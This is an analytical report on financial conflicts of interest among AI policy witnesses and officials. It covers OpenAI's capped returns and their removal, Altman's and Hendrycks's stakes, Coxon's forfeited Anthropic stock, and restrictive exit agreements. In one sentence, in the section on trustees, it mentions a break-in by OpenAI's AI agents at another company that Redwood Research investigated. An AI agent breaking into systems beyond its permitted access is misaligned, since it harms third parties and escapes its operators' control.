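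Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Moskovitz and Tuna's main grantmaker and has funded AI safety work for years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) linked some of that money to the White House. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, almost all of the center's funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

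In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about such arrangements. He wrote that there were reasonable concerns that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", and named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts from universities. The newspaper asked the RAND Corporation for comment from Matheny, who then led it, but printed no reply.

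The evidence for a conflict of interest here is weak. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, which the federal government reimbursed each month, and no fellowship paid him. The Examiner did not report that he or Matheny owned Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed, and the first major chip controls, in October 2022, came months before Anthropic released Claude. As the newspaper acknowledged, donors often support people who already agree with them.

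Cruz's broader concern is harder to dismiss, because a donor who funds most of a small field helps decide which experts a government can find. Section 208 would not cover this influence, because it attributes an employer's financial interests to an official but not those of the employer's donors. Asking officials about their shares would not reveal it either. Fuller disclosure would have to include the names of their former employers' main funders and what those funders own.

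Anthropic also gave $40 million directly to Public First Action in 2026, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. When it announced a donation, Anthropic said it was giving partly to draw attention to the debate. The money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund's shares, so the fund's ban on political giving didn't apply. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a related political committee, and five Anthropic employees gave it a total of $2.2 million, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If an Anthropic employee and someone from Public First Action both testify for the same bill, a committee should not count them as two independent supporters.

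Political donations can also show whether employees will act against their financial interests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a network that spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported state AI safety laws. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees were not blindly following their employer. If the donors own OpenAI shares, they gave money to support rules that might lower the value of those shares, and did so against their president's wishes. The donations were small, averaging about $5,400, but they are more convincing than a larger promise because the employees have already given the money.

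Officials can also benefit from donations of AI wealth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings program named after the president. The administration would get some of the credit for this gift to children while it was deciding how to regulate Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that the donor wanted anything in return. A donor could avoid raising that question by choosing a cause in which no official has a political interest.

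The House disclosure form doesn't require witnesses to name private donors, so a think tank whose largest funder owns Anthropic shares could testify on an AI bill without mentioning those shares. Donors can reduce the pressure on such groups by making long grants that don't need renewing and by encouraging the groups to find other funders. Pham-Kanter's results for drug advisers with several corporate ties suggest that having several funders might help, although AI policy groups would need donors whose interests differ.

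## Capped returns

A founder who has pledged shares can still decide to keep them. OpenAI adopted a firmer constraint in 2019, when it capped how much its investors and employees could ever make from the company. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the cap was legally binding, but OpenAI abolished it in 2025.

### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and soon needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that would pay investors and employees a "capped return". The company negotiated each holder's cap in advance, and returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

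OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post written to correct the belief that all investors had the same cap. The mistake is still common. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts Microsoft's limit at 100 times its initial investment, but OpenAI said that Microsoft was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019).

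Employees received profit participation units, which were essentially rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits. Staff could sell them to investors when the company arranged a tender offer. Victor and Woo describe one such round in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The 2019 announcement gave no figure for employees' caps. A multiple is also harder to define for employees because they contribute work instead of money, so the company has to pick a starting value, such as what the units were worth on the day it granted them.

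The subsidiary had about 100 employees, including a policy team, so the cap applied to people who dealt with governments as well as to engineers. OpenAI also allowed only board members without a financial stake to vote on decisions where the interests of people with stakes might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

Altman used the cap to reassure people outside the company. In May 2023, he wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that "binding legal commitments" limited the profit of investors and employees. That same month, in *Read TIME’s Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Felsenthal asked him why the public should trust a for-profit company to put the world's good first. Altman answered that OpenAI was a nonprofit with a capped-profit subsidiary. When Felsenthal objected that capped profit is still profit, Altman agreed but said that a technology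 like this needed unusual incentives.

### What growth is worth to a capped holder

A capped holder receives the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(*V*, *C*)

*V* is what the stake would be worth without a cap, and *C* is the cap. Suppose someone invests $1 million with a cap of $100 million. The table shows what they would gain or lose if the company's value and *V* both changed by 10 percent just before the payout.

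| Value of the stake without a cap | Holder would receive | Gain from a 10 percent rise | Loss from a 10 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $95 million | $95 million | $5 million | $9.5 million |
| $300 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The cap removes the incentive entirely only once the stake has reached it. When the stake is worth $5 million, the cap makes no difference. At $95 million, it removes almost half of the gain, so the holder has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news. At $300 million, the holder no longer benefits from growth and loses nothing unless the stake falls by more than two-thirds.

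A cap makes big gambles less attractive as the stake approaches it. Suppose the company could rush out a risky model that has an even chance of tripling its value or destroying it. An uncapped holder with $95 million would end up with $142.5 million on average, so the gamble looks good. With a $100 million cap, the average falls to $50 million, and the holder should want the company to be careful. But for a holder with $5 million, the gamble is worth $7.5 million on average with or without the cap.

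A capped witness therefore has less interest in extreme growth but as much interest as anyone in ordinary growth and in the company's survival. A bill that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the holder with $5 million the full $250,000. The holder with $300 million could ignore that bill but would still oppose one that might bankrupt the company.

Legislators who learn that a witness's returns are capped also need to know how close the witness is to the cap, which they can't infer from a job title. If a company caps each employee's shares at ten times their price when the employee joined, someone who joined at $3 a share reaches the cap at $30, while someone who joined at $75 reaches it at $750. If the shares trade at $83, the first employee gains nothing from a further rise and the second gains in full, even if they do the same work.

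A cap on returns has no practical effect if it is set high enough. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the November listing, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, would reach the cap when the company was worth about $110 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, made a similar point in 2026 while suing OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits were consistent with the company's promises, Musk replied that "it depends on how high the cap is" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

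### Why OpenAI removed the cap

OpenAI's main reason for removing the cap was to raise money. Investors putting in large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024. The Fletcher School's article reports that OpenAI had already raised $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it switched to uncapped shares.

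Altman gave another reason in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He argued that the structure no longer made sense now that many companies were building AGI, and announced a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

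The change was complete on October 28, 2025, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the announcement by OpenAI's chair. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati had reported in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means* that the plan included exchanging employees' profit units for more traditional stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the resulting split. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation will get more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI did not say how many.

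Critics thought the nonprofit had given up far too much. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argued that the caps would have mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well, so nobody would fight to remove them without seeing a real chance of that. This is a good answer to Altman's letter, because investors would have lost nothing by leaving the caps in place if competition were going to keep profits ordinary. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had argued that the caps did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. The terms of the $6.6 billion deal are evidence against this, since those investors plainly minded the caps, although they invested while the caps still existed.

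Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. Everyone except the foundation held 74 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $370 billion. On those figures, investors and staff immediately owned almost $100 billion more than the caps would ever have let them receive. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI kept many of the caps private and later investors may have added to the total.

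In return, the foundation now benefits from ordinary growth, whereas before it would have had to wait for other holders to reach their caps. It can also halt a model's release, as *November update* acknowledges; the update comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original restructuring plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions for not objecting, none of which limits what a shareholder can earn. One condition requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

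### A cap that the company can change

The "binding legal commitments" that Altman described to the Senate lasted another 29 months. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, and here investors and staff stood to gain from doing so. The nonprofit would lose the excess profits, but its board also oversaw the business that was seeking the investors' money. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected on the public's behalf, but they bargained over governance instead.

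OpenAI had warned from the start that it might update the structure as the world changed. According to the forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a $100 million cap would grow to $207 million after four years and $619 million after ten. A stake that started below the cap and grew by less than 20 percent a year would never reach it.

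Holders have the most to gain from removing a cap when they are about to reach it, so a cap that the company can change is least reliable just when it would start to limit their returns. Holders who expect the company to remove the cap will also behave partly as if it were already gone. For the holder with a $300 million stake and a $100 million cap, an even chance that the company drops the cap before paying out makes a 10 percent rise in the stake's value worth $15 million on average, rather than nothing.

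OpenAI's cap even created a new conflict of interest. In 2025, two state attorneys general had to decide on a restructuring that could make employees' capped units more valuable. An employee who held these units and assured those officials that the restructuring would benefit the public had a financial interest in their decision.

A company could make a cap more credible by giving an independent charity both the excess profits and a veto over any change to the cap. The charity's directors should have no role in the company, and even then they might agree to a change if the company offered the charity enough. A legislator could at least ask a witness whose returns are capped who has the power to raise the cap.

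### Limits that would bind sooner

A cap set in dollars can be reached much sooner than a cap of 100 times the investment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked him about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A 1 percent rise in OpenAI's value now adds nearly $300 million to Brockman's stake, but it would add nothing if OpenAI had permanently capped him at $1 billion.

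A company could set a much lower cap for the staff it sends to talk to governments. It could also pay them cash instead of shares, or put the same amount into a diversified fund. The table compares these designs for an employee who would otherwise own $5 million in vested company shares, when a bill cuts the company's value by 5 percent. Under every design, the employee still depends on the company for a job.

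| Form of pay | Loss from the bill | Remaining interest in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $250,000 | Any rise or fall |
| Shares with a $100 million cap | $250,000 | Any rise or fall, until the stake has grown twentyfold |
| Shares with a $1 million cap | Nothing | Only a fall of more than 80 percent |
| Cash | Nothing directly | None |
| $5 million in a diversified fund | $3,750, if the company makes up 1.5 percent of the fund | Very small |

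Only staff who have reached the $1 million cap stop gaining from a higher share price. A new hire with $400,000 in shares has as much reason as any other shareholder to want the price to rise, at least until it reaches two and a half times its current level. Staff already at the cap also have less reason to stay at the company.

Paying policy staff in cash is the simplest design. A young company may have little cash to spare, but an established one could probably afford to pay a few dozen people this way. The company would have to be careful with bonuses, because a $100,000 bonus for defeating a bill would give an employee a more direct incentive than shares do.

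A diversified fund, which US conflict rules exempt, lets staff keep some investment growth without tying it to their employer. This works less well when a law affects the whole industry, because many broad funds now hold a lot of technology stock. If an employee had $5 million in a fund, companies that depend on AI made up 30 percent of it, and the law cut their value by 5 percent, the employee would lose $75,000.

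OpenAI's old cap covered everyone, including its policy team, and is the closest known example of a leading AI company using one of these designs. OpenAI no longer uses the cap, and all its shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. Other companies may have private arrangements with their policy staff, whose individual pay they rarely have to publish.

Special pay for policy staff would also miss many of the people legislators find most convincing. A safety researcher who explains a test to a committee may never have worked in the policy department, and the founders who decide what the company will support would keep their shares. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article on AI, argues that companies trying to protect a social mission must pay attention to everyone who receives equity, not just traditional stockholders. A company following this advice could offer cash or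 a diversified fund to any employee who regularly advises governments, but this would not affect the shares those employees already own.

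## Holding no shares, selling them or forfeiting them

Some people who speak about AI policy go further than a pledge or a cap and own no shares in the company concerned. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had none in OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks gave up a stake in a startup while campaigning for a California AI bill, and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic before any of his stock vested. All three still had other interests that a listener might want to know about.

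### Altman's answer to the Senate

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Kennedy then suggested that Altman must make a lot of money. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he did the job because he loved it.

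The exchange made Altman look like a witness with nothing to gain. No evidence has emerged that he held OpenAI shares in his own name, but he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He confirmed this in court three years later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In December 2024, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had once held OpenAI equity through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia and had sold it. It is unclear whether he still had that holding at the time of the exchange.

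Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman in 2023, later wrote that the answer was "only half the truth" and guessed that the Y Combinator interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman called the interest "immaterial" in June 2023 (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). Both could be right, because Altman is a billionaire and that amount could be immaterial to him.

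The best available figure for Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI is shaky because it comes from one unnamed source, who told the technology blogger Gruber (2026) that the stake was about 0.6 percent. That was worth just over $5 billion when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Altman's share of it isn't public. If he were entitled to 1 percent, his interest would be worth about $51 million and would gain about $510,000 if OpenAI's value rose by 1 percent. An interest that is immaterial to Altman could therefore be ten times as large as an Anthropic employee's $5 million in stock.

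Indirect stakes also affect people who vouch for a witness. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has commented publicly on Altman's record there. Gruber argued that the firm's stake doesn't invalidate Graham's opinion, but that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should mention the stake.

Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman's Senate answer in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman's lawyers accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled the Senate.

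His answer was accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete about his other financial interests. He could have added one sentence saying that he had a small interest through Y Combinator and large investments in companies that might do business with OpenAI.

Someone who owns no shares today may also hope to receive some later. Fortune (2024) reported that, sixteen months after the hearing, OpenAI was considering giving Altman a 7 percent stake that could be worth more than $10 billion. Altman told staff that reports of a giant stake were untrue, and he still held no shares directly in May 2026. But at a valuation of $852 billion, a 7 percent stake would be worth about $60 billion, and a chief executive who might one day receive such a stake has good reason to want the company to grow.

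Investors told Fortune that they would normally worry about a chief executive without shares, because shares give an executive the same interest as the investors. A legislator worries about an executive who does hold shares, for the same reason.

### Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman's other investments are much larger than anything he is likely to have through Y Combinator. At the end of 2025, his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, according to a court exhibit described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging drugs. He had also held a stake in Reddit worth over $600 million when the company went public in 2024,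 but had sold it by the end of 2025.

The size of a deal is a poor measure of the size of the conflict of interest. OpenAI had a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. He owned about a third of Helion, though it had never sold OpenAI any power.

Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of the 2024 Helion agreement. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. It didn't cover everything he had done before then, and he said he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power.

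He helped negotiate OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit while he owned Reddit shares. He explained that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to join because he knew the most about it, and that the board would approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". These are sensible precautions, but most people would not call it a recusal when the conflicted person takes part in the negotiation.

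The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on May 8 about these conflicts. It cited press reports that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. At that valuation a one-third stake is worth almost $12 billion, so the deal would have made Altman about $10 billion richer on paper. The committee asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 by May 22. Ten Republican state attorneys general separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before it went public.

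The committee's stated concern was that executives might use charitable money to raise the value of their own companies. Altman's investments matter to policy because their value can depend on his advice to legislators. He put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and suggested it to OpenAI's board as a partner before he testified in 2023. The model licensing he proposed that day would have affected Helion only remotely, but his 2025 testimony that AI needs far more energy was directly relevant to it.

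A person can also control an investment without having a financial interest in it. Until 2024 Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which was investing $175 million from partners such as Microsoft. OpenAI said that he had no financial interest in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary (NDTV). An ordinary question about what he owned would have revealed the fund but might have missed his interest in Y Combinator's holding. A legislator should therefore ask a witness, "Which companies would make you richer if we followed your advice?"

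### Trustees with no financial interest

Anthropic has tried to fill its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, with people who hold no stake. Trustees gain nothing personally if the directors they elect put growth ahead of safety.

The trustees' job requires them to have no financial interest, whereas Altman's lack of shares was a personal choice that he or the board could reverse. Trustees also don't run the company, so they have less of the power and status that can bias a chief executive. A trustee would be a useful witness on whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, but a poor one on how its models work.

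Even trustees can have an indirect interest. The trust's original members included the heads of two global health charities, Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Charities like these could plausibly receive some of the money that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away, and a rise in the share price would increase that amount. There is no evidence that this has influenced a trustee, but a rule about personal shareholdings wouldn't cover this kind of interest.

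Even a researcher who investigates AI companies and holds no shares in them may work in a field that will grow if those shares do well. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

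### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks, whose group's political affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047, testified for the bill before a state Judiciary Committee on July 2, 2024. Two weeks later, Gray Swan, the startup he had co-founded, launched publicly with two AI safety products.

Gorrell (2024) set out the case against Hendrycks soon afterward in the technology news site Pirate Wires. The bill would have required outside audits of large AI models, which would have created demand for safety tools. Hendrycks could have profited from a market he had helped create, and his company might have attracted customers because its co-founder had helped draft the rules.

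Hendrycks replied that auditors would check whether a developer had done what it said, much as an accounting firm does, and would not judge the quality of the testing. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that an auditor would still need test results, which developers could produce with a tool like Gray Swan's. This was a good reply, because a company can benefit from a law that requires audits without doing the audits itself.

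On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) published a statement denying any connection. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and that its products "are not and will not be designed" to meet the bill's audit requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The denial wasn't enough. Gray Swan could sincerely have had no interest in the audit business in 2024 and still changed its mind if the law passed, and it couldn't stop developers from buying its products to prepare for an audit. Once Hendrycks had no stake, it mattered much less who was right about the market, because he wouldn't profit either way.

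His supporters saw the decision as proof of character. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, said he had gained a reputation for being "incorruptible" and credited him with giving away about $20 million in AI company equity. A later footnote corrected this, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down. Refusing $20 million is a much bigger sacrifice than leaving a young startup, but the evidence that he refused it is his own account.

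Hendrycks told TechCrunch that he had divested to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. The challenge was fair. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose article against the bill influenced members of Congress, had founded a billion-dollar AI startup. One of the startup's backers, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against the bill, and neither her article nor the members' statements mentioned the startup.

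Critics held the timing against Hendrycks, who gave up the stake only after they had complained and three weeks after he had testified. When the committee heard him, he still owned part of a company that was not yet publicly known. But divesting did remove his financial interest for the remaining two months of the campaign, until the governor vetoed the bill.

The critics had no similar complaint about his other jobs. He advised xAI for $1 a year and no equity, which he told Time was to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, for $12 a year and no equity, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024). Token pay removes the financial interest, but the adviser still has a relationship with the company. xAI supported SB 1047 and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed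 it, so a skeptic could wonder whether advising xAI influenced his view of a law that affected its rivals.

It isn't clear that large shareholders stood to lose much from the bill. Astral Codex Ten notes that the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have lifted those shares by about a third of the damage investors expected the bill to cause. Since the shares only matched the index, investors apparently expected very little damage. The comparison doesn't cover investors in private AI startups, whose shares have no daily price.

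### Jacob Coxon leaves before his stock vests

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 in a post that reached more than 115 million views. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were not saying so as a marketing trick. He had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before any stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

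When AI company staff warn of disaster, people often suspect them of making the product sound powerful to raise the company's value. Coxon answered that suspicion by telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Other researchers had resigned over safety, but usually after years of work, when they presumably owned vested shares.

The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $5 million, vesting evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it, or $625,000, by staying two more months. He also gave up the chance to earn the rest, but anyone who leaves a well-paid job gives up future earnings. The $625,000 matters more as evidence, because he could have collected it and then posted the same warning.

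Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, a former employer. Those shares would probably lose value if his warning led governments to slow down the whole industry, so he would have been speaking against his own interest. He could gain, though, if it only hurt Anthropic's reputation and sent its customers to OpenAI. Most of what he said applied to every leading developer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which someone trying to help OpenAI would be unlikely to volunteer.

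Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept his job and gave up no stock to say this, but he contradicted the impression most employers would want to give two months before a listing. For a legislator trying to find out whether the danger is real, a senior specialist's agreement is at least as useful as Coxon's loss of shares, although two people from the same company may share the same mistakes.

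### Equity as a restraint on speech

Employees who quit normally forfeit their unvested stock. OpenAI also threatened to take back vested equity from departing employees who refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement barred them from criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He was a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He expected refusing to cost him about $1.7 million, which he estimated at 85 percent of his family's wealth. Anthropic's co-founders would each have to give up about $17 billion to lose the same share of their holdings.

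Vox reported on the agreements that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take such equity back. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the clause and released most former employees from the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

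Agreements like these damage the credibility of people who sign them and of people who never saw one. Suppose a committee hears from ten former employees and none criticizes the company. That would be good evidence that they saw nothing wrong if all ten were free to speak, but almost no evidence if they might lose their savings for complaining. The secrecy made this worse, because legislators couldn't tell which former employees had signed.

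A company can keep shareholders quiet without such a clause. While it is private, it can decide who may sell shares in a tender offer, so a former employee with most of their wealth in the company has reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI later said that former staff could sell on the same terms as current staff. That helps only if former staff trust the company not to change the terms again. A public listing solves the problem more reliably.

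### What a sacrifice proves

Economists call an act like Kokotajlo's a costly signal, an act that is much easier to justify for people who believe what they say than for people who don't. Few people would give up $1.7 million to support a claim they thought was false, so such a sacrifice is strong evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

Giving up shares can make a warning more credible, as the earlier Bayesian example shows. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Among AI company staff, 40 percent give their honest judgment, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent would call the model dangerous regardless because the publicity helps the company. A warning alone then raises the legislator's estimate only to 57.5 percent. Suppose also that one in ten of the honest staff who see a danger would give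 up their shares over it, but only one in 300 of the exaggerators would. A warning from someone who has given up their shares then raises the estimate to 77 percent.

The table adds a harder question, on which even honest staff are right only 60 percent of the time.

| What the legislator hears | Honest staff are right 80 percent of the time | Honest staff are right 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
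| A warning | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| A warning from someone who gave up shares | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| A warning from someone certain to be honest | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The sacrifice removes most of the doubt about the witness's honesty, but no sacrifice could raise the belief above the figures in the bottom row. Whether AI could kill everyone by 2030 is probably closer to the harder question, because nobody has seen anything like it happen. Coxon's resignation is much better evidence for his other claim, that people who build AI sincerely fear this, because he was one of them and acted on the fear.

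Giving something up may even make a person less willing to reconsider. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some students go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group. Those students rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than students who got in more easily. The usual explanation is that people don't like to think they suffered for nothing. Someone who gave up a fortune because they believed AI was dangerous might find it painful to conclude five years later that it wasn't.

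Giving up shares does not remove a person's other interests. Someone who resigns publicly may gain a large audience, a book contract or a job at a nonprofit that agrees with them. These rewards are usually worth much less than the equity, but dramatic warnings are more likely to earn them than dull ones.

A sale at the market price is much weaker evidence of sincerity than a forfeiture, because the seller gets the money, but it removes the financial interest just as well. Neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan appears to have disclosed whether he received a fair price for his stake. If he did, he lost little by divesting, and the bill still couldn't make him richer through the company. A sale should satisfy a committee that only wants an adviser without a conflict. The financial loss matters when listeners doubt that the person means what they say.

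### Who could afford to speak

If legislators trusted only people who had given up their shares, they would hear mainly from the rich and from people already convinced that AI is very dangerous. Altman could do without OpenAI equity because, as he said in 2023, he already had "enough money". A researcher with children and a mortgage may not be able to give up $600,000. Those who give up their shares anyway will mostly be people like Coxon and Kokotajlo, who think the danger is so great that the money hardly matters. An engineer who thinks that AI is moderately risky and that a particular bill is badly drafted has no reason to give up shares.

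Anthropic's listing has made it easier for some staff to leave. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich employees would leave (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Once the lock-ups end, those with vested stock can sell it, resign and say what they like without a financial interest in the company. That would widen the range of former insiders who can testify, but it would still favor people who joined early.

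Others couldn't sell even if a committee asked them to. According to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he thought AI companies were tremendously overvalued. He still held $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he couldn't sell. A rule against shareholders would have excluded him, although few witnesses on overvaluation would be easier to believe, since he was telling the public that his own shares were worth less than their official value.

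The objection is much weaker for official posts. The head of an agency that licenses AI models makes decisions that companies must obey, and a government can pay that person a salary and wait for them to sell their shares. A committee needs a witness for only a few hours and can check their claims with other people.
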